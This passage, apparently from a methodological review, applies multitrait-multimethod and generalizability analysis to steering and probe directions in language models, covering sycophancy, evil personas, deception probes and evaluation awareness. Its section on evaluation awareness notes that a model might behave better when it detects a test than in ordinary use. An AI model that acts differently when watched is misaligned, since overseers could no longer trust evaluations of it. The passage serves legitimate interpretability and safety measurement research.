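After subtracting the average within each method, any same-trait agreement above −.5 passes the headline comparison when there are three traits. In Case A, the subtraction removes $g$ and $m$, so the expected same-trait agreement becomes $t/(t + i + e) = .20/.40 = .50$. The same directions that failed the comparison by .05 before the subtraction pass it by 1.00 afterward. The .50 value is still useful, but researchers should compare it with the values from shuffled trait labels and ignore the same-method entries.

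The subtraction also makes directions less reliable, because error is a larger share of what remains. In Case B, reliability would fall from .95 to $(t + i)/(t + i + e) = .20/.25 = .80$. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues saw a similar fall when they removed the direction shared by their six roles. At the layer they used in Llama, each role's repeated extractions had an average cosine between .91 and .95 before the removal and between .77 and .86 after it.

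They also measured how much of each role vector lay along the shared direction, which they computed as the average of the six role vectors. Across the two models, this share was 36 to 84% of the vector's squared length. Part of it comes from defining the shared direction as an average, since six unrelated vectors of equal length would each have 17% of their squared length along their average. The share was also a poor guide to the effect on behaviour. In Qwen, steering with the whole vector raised the rate of successful role-play by 22.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 points for the role-specific part alone and only 4.4 for the shared part.

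Whether to remove a general component depends on what it represents. Schmitt and Stults describe a study by Holzbach, who statistically removed supervisors' overall impression of each employee from their ratings of specific qualities. The average correlation between the qualities fell from .62 to .12. Removing the overall impression improves the ratings if it was bias, but discards accurate information if good employees really are good at most things. Similarly, if sycophancy is partly a form of misbehaviour, removing everything it shares with other misbehaviour removes some of the trait.

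### Generalizability theory

The additive model is a simple case of generalizability theory. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) describes the theory as a framework for separating several sources of error in a measurement procedure. Researchers first estimate how much variation comes from each facet and each combination of facets. Then, in a decision study, they use these estimates to predict how dependable an average over more conditions would be.

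For directions, a decision study can show whether averaging over several methods would help. Take two directions for one trait, each an average over $n$ methods, with no method in common. Their expected agreement is

$$\frac{g + t}{g + t + (m + i + e)/n}.$$

In Case A, this rises from .55 with one method each to .79 with three. Two directions for different traits, each averaged over the same three methods, have an expected agreement of $(g + m/3)/.70 \approx .62$. The averaged directions therefore pass the headline comparison that the single-method ones failed. Averaging doesn't help in Case B, because every method contributes the same general component. As the number of methods grows, the agreement between directions for different traits rises from .70 towards $g/(g+t) \approx .82$, because averaging removes the noise and method effects that lowered it.

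*EviDial* shows how such a coefficient works with real data. It used five protocols to judge whether a conversation contained enough information to assess each depression symptom. The variance was .054 between participants, .131 between symptoms within a participant and .050 in the residual. The coefficient for an average over all five protocols is

$$\frac{.054 + .131}{.054 + .131 + .050/5} \approx .949.$$

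The coefficient would be about .79 for a single protocol. *EviDial* points out that neither this coefficient nor a related one shows that the judgments are correct, because all five protocols could agree on the same mistake.

Each added facet increases the number of effects to estimate. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses people, models, prompt templates, answer formats and views of the data, which gives 31 effects. It solves for the most complex interaction first and works down to the simpler effects. Some of the variance estimates come out negative, although a true variance can't be. The paper keeps these negative values while solving for the remaining effects, then reports them as zero. Directions may need the same treatment. For example, if agreement between different traits measured by the same method is .40 and the baseline is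 .45, the estimated method share is −.05. With only one observation per combination, the most complex interaction can't be separated from random error, which is why the procedure above extracts every direction twice.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* computes a ratio that compares the part of a model's preferences that changes with the measuring instrument to the part that stays the same. The equivalent for directions is $i/(t+i)$, which is about .33 in Case A. A value near 1 would mean that what looks specific to a trait changes from one method to the next.

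All these estimates are very uncertain when there are few conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how far measured differences in safety between models would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the coefficient was .251, with a 95% interval from 0 to .879. Even that interval came from resampling only the models, and its upper end depends on the particular four benchmarks, according to the study.

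### Factor models and the extended procedure

The additive model gives every unit the same shares, so it can't show that one direction is much better than another. Confirmatory factor models can. In the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's design, the score of unit $ab$ is

$$x_{ab} = \lambda_{ab}\,\tau_a + \kappa_{ab}\,\mu_b + \varepsilon_{ab},$$

where $\tau_a$ is a person's level on trait $a$, $\mu_b$ is the effect of method $b$ on that person and $\varepsilon_{ab}$ is what neither explains. The loadings $\lambda_{ab}$ and $\kappa_{ab}$ differ from unit to unit. Traits may correlate with each other, and so may methods.

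This flexibility makes the model hard to estimate. With three traits and three methods, it has 33 unknowns and 45 variances and covariances. With only two methods, it has 22 unknowns and 21 variances and covariances, so there is no unique solution. Marsh and colleagues report that the model often fails to converge or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions, such as those that assume uncorrelated methods or drop one method factor, are more stable but restrict the form method effects can take. Switching to multilevel analysis doesn't avoid the problem because, according to *A Multilevel Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis*, on a classical matrix it is equivalent to a factor model with extra restrictions.

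Marsh and colleagues propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's criteria and testing them more carefully. Their extended procedure measures each trait-method unit with several items, ideally three or more, and fits one factor to each unit. It needs no separate trait and method factors, and they say it rarely has trouble converging. The correlations between the factors are corrected for measurement error. Each criterion then becomes a difference between average correlations, with a standard error. In the student data, the same averages give a general share of .15, a trait share of .28, a method share of .24 and a remainder of .33.

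They also found that the agreement between measures depended on the combination of trait and subject, so no single set of shares describes every unit. Standard factor models would not capture this because their trait and method effects are purely additive.

Westen and Rosenthal use a simpler method, measuring how closely the observed pattern of correlations matches the pattern a theory predicts. This is easy to compute and to compare between studies. But a measure of pattern alone would not detect a large general component, because raising every entry by the same amount does not change the pattern.

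### What changes with vectors from one network

These methods come from studies of many people, and a few vectors from one network don't meet some of their assumptions, including those about sample size. Marsh and colleagues suggest at least 200 participants. If researchers correlate scores, texts take the place of participants, and a thousand texts are easy to find. That many texts make the correlations between these particular directions precise, but they add no traits or methods. Cosines have no equivalent of participants. A vector's thousands of coordinates are not independent observations, because rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the cosines. Standard errors designed for correlations across people therefore don't apply to cosines.

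Researchers could create a population of networks instead. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) made 73 to 89 variants of each of three base models, using system prompts, examples in the prompt and further training. It treated each model's variants as a population and looked for clusters among 19 traits. Researchers could also use scores from these variants to compute a matrix. However, each model's variants all come from one network, and the correlations would depend on which variants the researchers made.

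The additive model also assumes that traits are unrelated to each other and that methods are unrelated to each other. Suppose that in Case C, the trait parts of any two traits have a cosine of .5. The baseline rises from .05 to $.05 + .5 \times .65 = .375$, and the model now gives a general share of .375 and a trait share of .325. The increase in the general share comes entirely from overlap between the traits. Related methods have the same effect, for example when one language model writes the texts for several sources. A high baseline therefore shows that directions with different trait and method labels resemble each other, but it doesn't identify the cause.

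Averaging cosines with opposite signs can hide a general component. Suppose the matrix covers sycophancy, deception and kindness, and every direction contains a large component for disapproved behaviour, which is negative for kindness. The baseline cosines might be .5 for sycophancy with deception and −.5 for each of them with kindness. Their average is about −.17, from which a reader might conclude that the directions share nothing. If the researchers reverse kindness to unkindness under every method, the average is .5. They should choose every sign in advance, including this one, and publish the individual entries so readers can check both versions.

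## Evidence on one trait extracted by different methods

No known study fills a whole matrix for concept directions, but several extract one trait in more than one way and compare the results. These comparisons belong in the same-trait, different-method cells. They suggest that the choice of texts matters more than the choice of algorithm. The direction hardly changes when researchers keep a prompt's wording and change only the accompanying task, but the cosine between the two directions often falls below 0.5 when they reword the prompt or elicit the trait in another kind of text.

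### Rewording the prompt

The cleanest test of prompt wording concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Researchers want to detect it because a model might behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use. They usually compute a difference in means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a single-author preprint, varies only the wording of these prompts.

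Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. In one evaluation framing, human supervisors are watching the model for misconduct, and others present a benchmark or a leaderboard. In one deployment framing, the model is in a private chat that nobody records, and in another it is an agent halfway through a job for a user. All twelve framings use the same task texts. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 directions in each of ten chat models, which have 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

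Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading activations from the last token instead of averaging over the prompt made little difference (the average cosines were 0.9835 and 0.3520).

The 0.9995 is a split-half reliability, but a very lenient one, because both halves contain the same framings word for word. A direction extracted from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. Noël ran the same check on contrasting texts published by another researcher, Manek, in which the wording varies from item to item. For those texts, the cosine from a single item was only 0.138, and the split-half agreement was 0.931. A reliability close to 1 may therefore mean only that the same prompt appears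 in every example.

The 0.3749 also needs some unpacking. Because the tasks are identical, each direction is a simple subtraction,

$$v_{ij} = a_i - b_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the average activation under evaluation framing $i$ and $b_j$ is the average under deployment framing $j$. All 36 directions therefore come from only twelve averages, and many pairs of directions have one of them in common. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to what all of them share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. Under the additive model, these shares give the cosine to expect for each kind of pair:

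| Framing in common | Number of pairs | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 450 | 0.273 |
| Deployment framing | 90 | 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.588 |
| Evaluation framing | 90 | 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.672 |

The average over all 630 pairs is

$$\frac{450 \times 0.273 + 90 \times 0.588 + 90 \times 0.672}{630} \approx 0.375,$$

which matches the published figure. So the published average apparently includes pairs that share a framing, and directions that share neither agree at only about 0.27 (74 degrees). That lower figure is the better estimate of same-trait, different-method agreement.

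Part of the disagreement may come from the trait rather than the wording, since being watched by supervisors and being ranked on a leaderboard are different situations that a model could represent differently. But this can't explain the 31.5% that depends on the deployment framing, because no deployment framing describes a test. An agent halfway through a job differs from a partner in a private chat in many ways unrelated to evaluation, and the subtraction puts all of those differences into the direction.

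Noël compares directions only for evaluation awareness, so the study has reliability and same-trait comparisons but no comparisons between different traits, either within one method or across methods. Without those, we can't tell how much of the 0.27 is specific to evaluation and how much comes from writing all the framings as notices in the same style. The study includes a second concept, refusal, but uses it only to check scores.

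### From directions to scores

Researchers use evaluation-awareness directions to give each model a score. They usually use a direction to sort 400 texts into "testing" and "deployment", and the score is how far the direction's AUROC lies from 0.5 at the best layer. In earlier studies, Chaudhary and colleagues found that larger models score higher, while Manek found the opposite.

Noël obtained both results from the same four Qwen2.5 models by changing the framings. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and it was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of framings. With one evaluation framing held fixed, changing the deployment framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. With only four models, noise could easily produce both signs, but the slopes were reproducible. When Noël split the scoring texts in half and computed all 36 slopes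 on each half, the two sets correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the Spearman–Brown correction.

In a generalizability analysis, consistent differences between the four models account for just 0.8% of the variance in scores. This share varies between model families, and was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. The main obstacle to a dependable ranking is that different framings rank the models differently. For the usual design, with one framing and one sample of texts, the generalizability coefficient is 0.018. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited texts, but to 0.541 with unlimited framings. Noël estimates that a dependable ranking would take about nine framings if models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

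Even details that researchers rarely report can affect the score. Noël wrote twelve versions of the scoring pipeline, all consistent with one published description. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source in that analysis. All these details are part of the method, so researchers need to keep them the same across the whole matrix.

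In the texts used for scoring, the "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "write". Any direction that responds to the format will therefore score well. To measure this effect, Noël randomly flipped some of the labels in Manek's example pairs, which removes the direction's meaning but keeps the rest of the procedure. The resulting directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

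This control undermines the scores but not the cosines, which don't depend on the scoring texts. If a researcher filled the matrix with correlations of scores on these 400 texts, the gap between the two formats would inflate the correlations.

### Description, dialogue and narration

Eliciting a trait in a different kind of text is a bigger change than rewording a notice. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this to extract vectors from the base versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers adapted the persona-vector pipeline to use prompts that describe a character called Alex and then begin a sentence for the model to finish, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

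These descriptions covered four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. The prompts for evil also took two other forms. In the dialogue form, the model is given examples of Alex's malicious advice and writes his next line in a conversation. In the narration form, it is given stories about malicious people and continues a short story. Different language models helped write the prompts for the three forms, and people edited the dialogues and stories. The forms are therefore more independent of each other than most pairs of methods in this literature.

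In both models, the three evil vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5. A repeat of the extraction in OLMo used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini as the judge that decided which responses to keep. Vectors that differed only in the judge had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. When the form of the text also differed, the cosines were 0.43 to 0.48. So the form of the text affects the vector far more than the judge does, at least when both judges filter responses to the same prompts.

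Noise may account for some of the disagreement between forms. In OLMo, 72% of the description pairs passed the filter, but only 28% of the narration pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs did. If each form started with the study's usual 100 prompts, the dialogue vector was computed from about 14 pairs. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't report split-half reliabilities, so readers can't correct the cosines for attenuation. Noise alone would explain a cosine of 0.47 only if the two reliabilities had a geometric mean of 0.47, which is low for a difference in means but possible with so few examples.

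They also tested whether each vector could steer OLMo in the other forms. The table shows how many points each vector added to the judge's rating of evil, which runs from 0 to 100. Without steering, the average ratings were between 1.3 and 1.9.

| Source of the vector | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
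| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All nine effects are statistically significant except that of the dialogue vector tested on narration. The effect depends more on the test than on the vector. A vector from the same form as the test has no consistent advantage. The narration vector works best on dialogue, and the description vector works best on narration. The three vectors agree much better by this measure than by cosine similarity.

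In Apertus, by contrast, the vector from the matching form works best in every test. On narration, for example, the narration vector produced an average rating of 21.3 and the dialogue vector 5.3. The ranking in OLMo also depends on the judge, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated the dialogue vector highest on dialogue. So the table shows that evil vectors can work outside the form they came from, but not that the form stops mattering for behaviour.

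The three forms may also elicit different kinds of evil. The researchers sorted the steered texts into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. In OLMo, harm as a means to an end was the most common category with every vector. Retaliation appeared more often with the description vector, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little harm for pleasure. These differences fit the third of Campbell and Fiske's explanations for poor convergence, that there is no single trait for the methods to measure. The low cosines could then be accurate, because each vector would capture a different mixture of related traits.

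A full matrix could help to decide between these explanations. Four traits and three forms would give twelve trait-method units, but the researchers extracted only six because the extra prompts took considerable human effort. They covered all four traits with descriptions, but only evil with the other two forms. The missing six would show whether evil from dialogue resembles evil from narration more than it resembles impoliteness from dialogue. Impoliteness would be the most useful comparison because its vector and the evil vector moved in parallel during OLMo's training.

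The study crosses all four traits with the two judges, which is formally a complete two-method design, and the same-trait cosines across judges are at least 0.93. But both methods use the same prompts and differ only in which responses they discard, so these high values are closer to reliabilities than to evidence of convergence.

### A model's own responses and written examples

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares a vector extracted from responses the model produces with one extracted from responses researchers write. The models answer multiple-choice questions that contain a hint towards a wrong answer, and the trait is mentioning the hint in the written reasoning. For the first vector, a judge sorts the model's own responses by whether they mention the hint. The second uses template responses that either mention the hint or ignore it.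 Both vectors are differences in means at the same layer, so the comparison isolates the source of the responses.

For a hint that cites a Stanford professor, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, but only 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The low cosines may reflect noise in the vectors extracted from the smaller models' own responses, rather than the lack of a consistent direction for this trait. On these questions, even the best layer's probe predicted whether a response would mention the hint with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.70, depending on the model and the hint.

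Templates can also make a trait look more consistent than it is. The study built template vectors for four hints and compared them at one middle layer of each model. The average cosine between hints was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B. When the vectors came from the model's own responses instead, the cosines in Gemma-3 4B ranged from −0.84 to 0.23.

This contrast is imperfect because the vectors from the model's own responses came from layers as far apart as 3 and 33. Still, the template vectors probably agree partly because the templates use similar wording for every hint. A researcher who had only the templates would conclude that Gemma-3 4B has a stable direction for mentioning hints, a conclusion that the model's own responses don't support.

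Comparisons between question sets also confound the texts with the layers. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from the model's own responses to GPQA and MMLU questions had a cosine of 0.78. The vector from its responses to BBH questions had cosines of only 0.15 and 0.04 with them, but it came from layer 3, while the others came from layers 15 and 10. According to the study, most of the poorly aligned vectors came from very early layers. Because the layer changed along with the questions, the BBH vector isn't evidence that the trait changes with the questions.

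### Algorithms and token positions

Some studies keep the texts the same and change how they turn activations into a direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) has the most systematic design of this kind. It covers three traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness, which means recognising that a situation could have serious consequences. Bajwa and Poesio computed five directions for each trait. Two were differences in means and two were linear probes, with one of each using the last token and the other using all the relevant tokens. The fifth came from a probe that learns which tokens to weight most. This gives fifteen trait-method units.

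They compare the five directions for each trait with one another, which fills same-trait cells for the algorithm and the token position. They make no comparisons between traits, and two features of the design would make such comparisons hard to interpret. First, they chose a separate layer for each trait (12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes). Second, each trait has its own kind of text:

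- For deception, a system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive, and the assistant then begins to state a true fact.
- For sycophancy, a professor asserts something, and the assistant either agrees with a false claim or states the truth.
- For high stakes, a user describes a situation that GPT-4o invented.

The second problem is more serious, because two sycophancy directions share all their texts, whereas a sycophancy direction and a deception direction from the same algorithm share none. The main comparison would therefore almost automatically favour the trait over the algorithm, even if the sycophancy directions mostly captured conversations with professors. The researchers exported directions from three of the algorithms for both sycophancy and high stakes at layers 6 to 10, so anyone could compute a small matrix of two traits and three algorithms, but it would still confound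 each trait with its texts.

Sycophancy also shows why agreement between algorithms is weak evidence for a trait. A sycophantic reply always repeats the professor's claim. So do 29% of the candid replies, because in those cases the professor was right. Now consider a direction that detects only whether the reply repeats the claim. It would rank a sycophantic reply above a candid one in 71% of pairs and tie in the other 29%, which gives an AUROC of

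$$0.71 + \tfrac12 \times 0.29 = 0.855.$$

The five directions scored between 0.928 and 0.976 on new examples from the same four subject areas, so they detect more than repetition. They scored between 0.802 and 0.879 on arithmetic claims, which were not in the training data. If the candid arithmetic replies include a similar share of honest agreements, a detector of repetition would score about as well on them. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut. Comparing the five directions can't reveal it either, because all five come from the same replies.

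Two algorithms can also classify equally well but steer the model differently. On held-out deception texts, the difference in means and the probe, both using all the relevant tokens, had an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers then steered the model while it read a transcript of an honest assistant, and asked it whether the assistant was being deceptive. They scaled the shift in its answer so that 0 means steering had no effect and 1 means the model answered as it did for a deceptive transcript. At the highest steering strength, the difference in means shifted the answer by 1.53 and the probe by only 0.13. On AI Liar, a separate set of 54 examples, the two shifts were small and had opposite signs (+0.05 and −0.09).

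Part of this gap may come from the choice of layers, because the researchers steered at the layers where the difference in means had the largest effect. The test also measures how the model judges a transcript, not how it behaves. When the model wrote its own replies to prompts from AI Liar and a set of role-played scenarios, steering only slightly changed how deceptive another model rated those replies.

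Testing each direction on new texts gives indirect evidence about the effect of changing the texts. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's formulas convert an AUROC into an approximate covariance-weighted cosine between the tested direction and the ideal probe for the new texts. The table applies them to the two directions that use all the relevant tokens:

| Trait and new texts | AUROC: difference in means | AUROC: probe | Implied weighted cosines |
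|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answer under honest or deceptive instructions (AI Liar) | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Deception, role-played lies | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.27 and 0.36 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.41 and 0.47 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic claims | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.51 and 0.55 |

The conversions are rough because these texts may not meet the formulas' assumptions, but the two algorithms' results never differ by more than 0.09 on the same texts, while results on the two sets of deception texts differ by 0.45 or more. AI Liar resembles the training data in that the answers are identical and only the instructions make one of them deceptive. In the role-played scenarios, the answers themselves contain the lies. A direction that captures being told to deceive would do well on AI Liar and badly on the role-played scenarios.

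Agreement across texts may be better in larger models. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-played lies in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and consider model size a plausible explanation for the higher score. If model size is the reason, the low values in the table are partly due to the small model used.

### Different characters

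*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports the most favourable figures. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for random pairs of traits. This gap may overstate discrimination between traits, since sign conventions alone could bring the second figure close to zero. A trait with two named ends, such as shy and bold, has no natural positive direction. If the order of the ends is arbitrary, positive and negative correlations between different traits balance out, however closely the traits are related. The same-trait figure doesn't have this problem, because both directions use the same order.

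The median absolute correlation between different traits would be more informative. Researchers would also need to separate the random pairs by whether the two traits came from the same characters, because only same-character pairs belong in the different-trait, same-method cells, whose values 0.595 would have to exceed.

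## Evidence on different traits and their shared good-versus-bad component

Several studies extract directions for many traits with a single method. With one partial exception, their results fill only the different-trait, same-method cells of a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### The Big Five traits

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) extracted a difference-in-means direction for each trait in four chat models, using 200 contrasting pairs per trait. For each of the ten pairs of traits, they averaged the cosine between the two directions over a range of layers.

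They describe the traits as weakly correlated on average, because the ten cosines have a mean of only 0.090 in Llama and 0.078 in Gemma. But these are signed means. Neuroticism has negative cosines with nearly all the other traits, while the other four have positive cosines with each other, so the two groups partly cancel. Reversing neuroticism, which turns it into emotional stability, removes most of the cancellation:

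| Model | Published mean cosine | Mean with neuroticism reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.078 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.215 | 0.380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.146 | 0.474 |

The overlap is about two to three times as large as the published means suggest. Qwen3.5-9B has the highest published mean, but Qwen3.5-27B has the most overlap once the signs are consistent.

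The sign of one trait also affects the comparison between models. Li and colleagues correlated the ten cosines from one model with the ten from another, found correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, and concluded that the models share the same geometry. For Llama and Gemma, reversing neuroticism lowers this correlation from 0.90 to 0.66. Much of the original agreement therefore comes from neuroticism opposing the other traits in both models. The two models are less similar in which of the remaining traits are close to each other.

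*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the persona-vector pipeline to extract a separate vector for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "dependable" and "careless" for conscientiousness. Opposite ends had strongly negative cosines, as expected. But "nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine, although they belong to different traits. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because texts about anxious people often describe lapses of attention.

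The steering results suggest another explanation for the shared component. A judge rated the unsteered model above 90 out of 100 for being dependable, compassionate and calm, and below 14 for being careless, self-interested and nervous. Prompts that elicit nervousness or carelessness therefore both move the model away from its default behaviour. The vectors for these two traits could share a component that reflects this change, even if the model represents the traits quite differently.

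How much trait vectors overlap also depends on the choice of traits. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits in three model families. Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over the dimensions available to it, and it reaches 100% when the vectors are all perpendicular and equally long. Vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs types were nearly perpendicular, with an effective rank of 97 to 99%, compared with 85% for an ad hoc set of traits.

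Vectors can have a high effective rank and still overlap considerably. On the usual definition, which uses the entropy of the singular values, five vectors with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair have an effective rank of about 97% of the maximum. That is roughly the overlap in Llama after reversing neuroticism, so "nearly perpendicular" and "a mean cosine of 0.3" may describe much the same data. The study also made the vectors exactly perpendicular by subtracting their projections onto one another, and this hardly changed the models' behaviour. So a low cosine between two trait vectors doesn't guarantee that steering with one will leave the other trait unchanged.

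### Distinguishable is not the same as distinct

A set of five traits contains few near-synonyms. *From Stories to Features* uses 1,036 concepts, so many more of them could be confused with one another. Each concept has a named opposite, such as warmth and coldness. Two language models wrote pairs of stories in five languages and ten genres. The stories in each pair share a premise and characters but show opposite ends of the contrast. The direction for a concept is the difference in means between 1,000 stories showing one end and 1,000 showing the other.

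In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm. To check that such neighbours are not just noisy estimates of one direction, the study splits each concept's stories in half and extracts a direction from each half to estimate the noise. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour is more than 2.4 times the distance due to noise, with both distances measured as the sine of an angle.

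This shows that the directions are statistically distinguishable, but they could still be mostly the same. At a cosine of 0.943, the angle between warmth and empathy is about 19 degrees, and 89% of the warmth direction's squared length lies along the empathy direction, leaving 11% specific to warmth. The noise is small because each direction comes from 2,000 stories, and the median cosine between halves is 0.994 to 0.995. With more stories, the noise would shrink further while the overlap stayed the same, so any two concepts that the model represents even slightly differently would eventually pass the test.

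The same concepts could fail the test with fewer stories. Two directions for one concept, each extracted from eight stories per end, had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. Nobody could reliably tell warmth from empathy with estimates that noisy. The test's result therefore depends on the sample size, whereas Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare how strongly measures agree.

The study also allows a rough version of their third criterion, because it extracts directions separately from each writing model's stories. In Qwen3-8B, directions for the same concept from the two writers have a median cosine of 0.870, lower than the 0.943 between warmth and empathy. If warmth's agreement across writers is close to that median, its direction changes more when a different language model writes the stories than when the concept changes to empathy, so it fails the criterion. Its actual agreement could be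 higher. Warmth would pass easily against most other concepts, since its median cosine with the other concepts is 0.163, although that figure mixes positive and negative values.

Other changes of method matter less. The median cosine between directions from one language and directions from the other four is about 0.95, and for genres it is about 0.92. Even the change of writer is mild, because both writers received the same instructions and the same two example stories.

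### Three behaviours with one name

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, extracted separate directions for flattery and for agreement with false claims, both of which are often called sycophancy. They extracted a third direction for genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. The claims were simple, such as "18 − 12 = 5", and the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim. They added compliments to some of the responses, independently of whether the claim was correct.

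Researchers extracted difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise from nine datasets, then compared the component that each behaviour's directions shared across datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose again to a moderate level from layer 30. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The same pattern appeared in four other models.

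The praise result is good evidence of discrimination, and it also limits how much the directions can have in common. Developers try to train away both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, so if every direction for disapproved behaviour contained a large shared component, these two should have a higher cosine similarity. The praise contrast compares responses with and without a compliment, and the answers are equally likely to be right on both sides, so it doesn't set generally good responses against generally bad ones.

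The separation between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret. Let $a$ be a vector for agreeing rather than disagreeing, and $c$ a vector for giving a correct answer rather than a wrong one. Genuine agreement combines agreement with a correct answer, and sycophantic agreement combines it with a wrong one. Suppose that all four combinations are equally common and that the two vectors simply add. Comparing each behaviour with all the other responses then gives directions proportional to

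$$v_{\text{genuine}} = a + c, \qquad v_{\text{sycophantic}} = a - c.$$

If $a$ and $c$ are perpendicular, their cosine is

$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert c \rVert^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.99 means $c$ is only about 7% as long as $a$, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is about 93% as long. So the two directions could move apart because the later layers represent whether the answer is correct, even if the model has no separate representations for sycophantic and genuine agreement.

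This simple model also predicts the steering results. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that adding the sycophantic direction made the network accept more false claims but hardly affected its acceptance of true ones. In the simple model, $a$ pushes the network to agree and $-c$ pushes it towards a wrong answer, so both favour accepting a false claim but they oppose each other when the claim is true. The experiments show that researchers can change the two behaviours separately, as Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude, but we would also expect this if the directions were different mixtures of agreement and correctness.

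### What the correlated directions have in common

The general component cancels out of the headline comparison, so researchers have to look for it separately. One way is to find the single direction that lies closest to all the concept directions. If $\hat v_k$ is the direction for concept $k$, scaled to length 1, this is the unit vector $u$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat v_k \cdot u)^2.$$

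Squaring removes the signs, so it doesn't matter whether a researcher lists a concept as honesty versus deception or deception versus honesty. This measure therefore avoids the cancellation that affected the Big Five.

*From Stories to Features* finds that the leading direction across all 1,036 concepts accounts for 22.8 to 24.6% of the squared length of the concept directions, depending on the model. For random directions, the figure would be about 0.2%. The study calls the leading direction valence, meaning how good or bad something is. In Llama, "earning trust versus breaking trust" has a cosine of 0.90 with valence, and "collaboration versus sabotage" has 0.87. The cosine for "exploitation versus mutual respect" is −0.80, which is negative because that pair lists the bad end first.

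Valence is the largest of several shared components. In Llama, a component for order and boundaries accounts for another 12.6%, and one for authenticity accounts for 10.0%. Six components account for about two thirds of a typical concept direction. The directions for two concepts can therefore have a high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to valence.

To check whether the shared component fits the name "good-versus-bad", the study computed a direction from the difference in means between five-star and one-star Amazon product reviews. This direction correctly ordered one-, two-, four- and five-star reviews on average at every layer. In the middle layers, it had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept direction, which closely follows the leading component. That is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but only about 9% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other,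 so most of the component is not the kind of goodness that customers see in a product.

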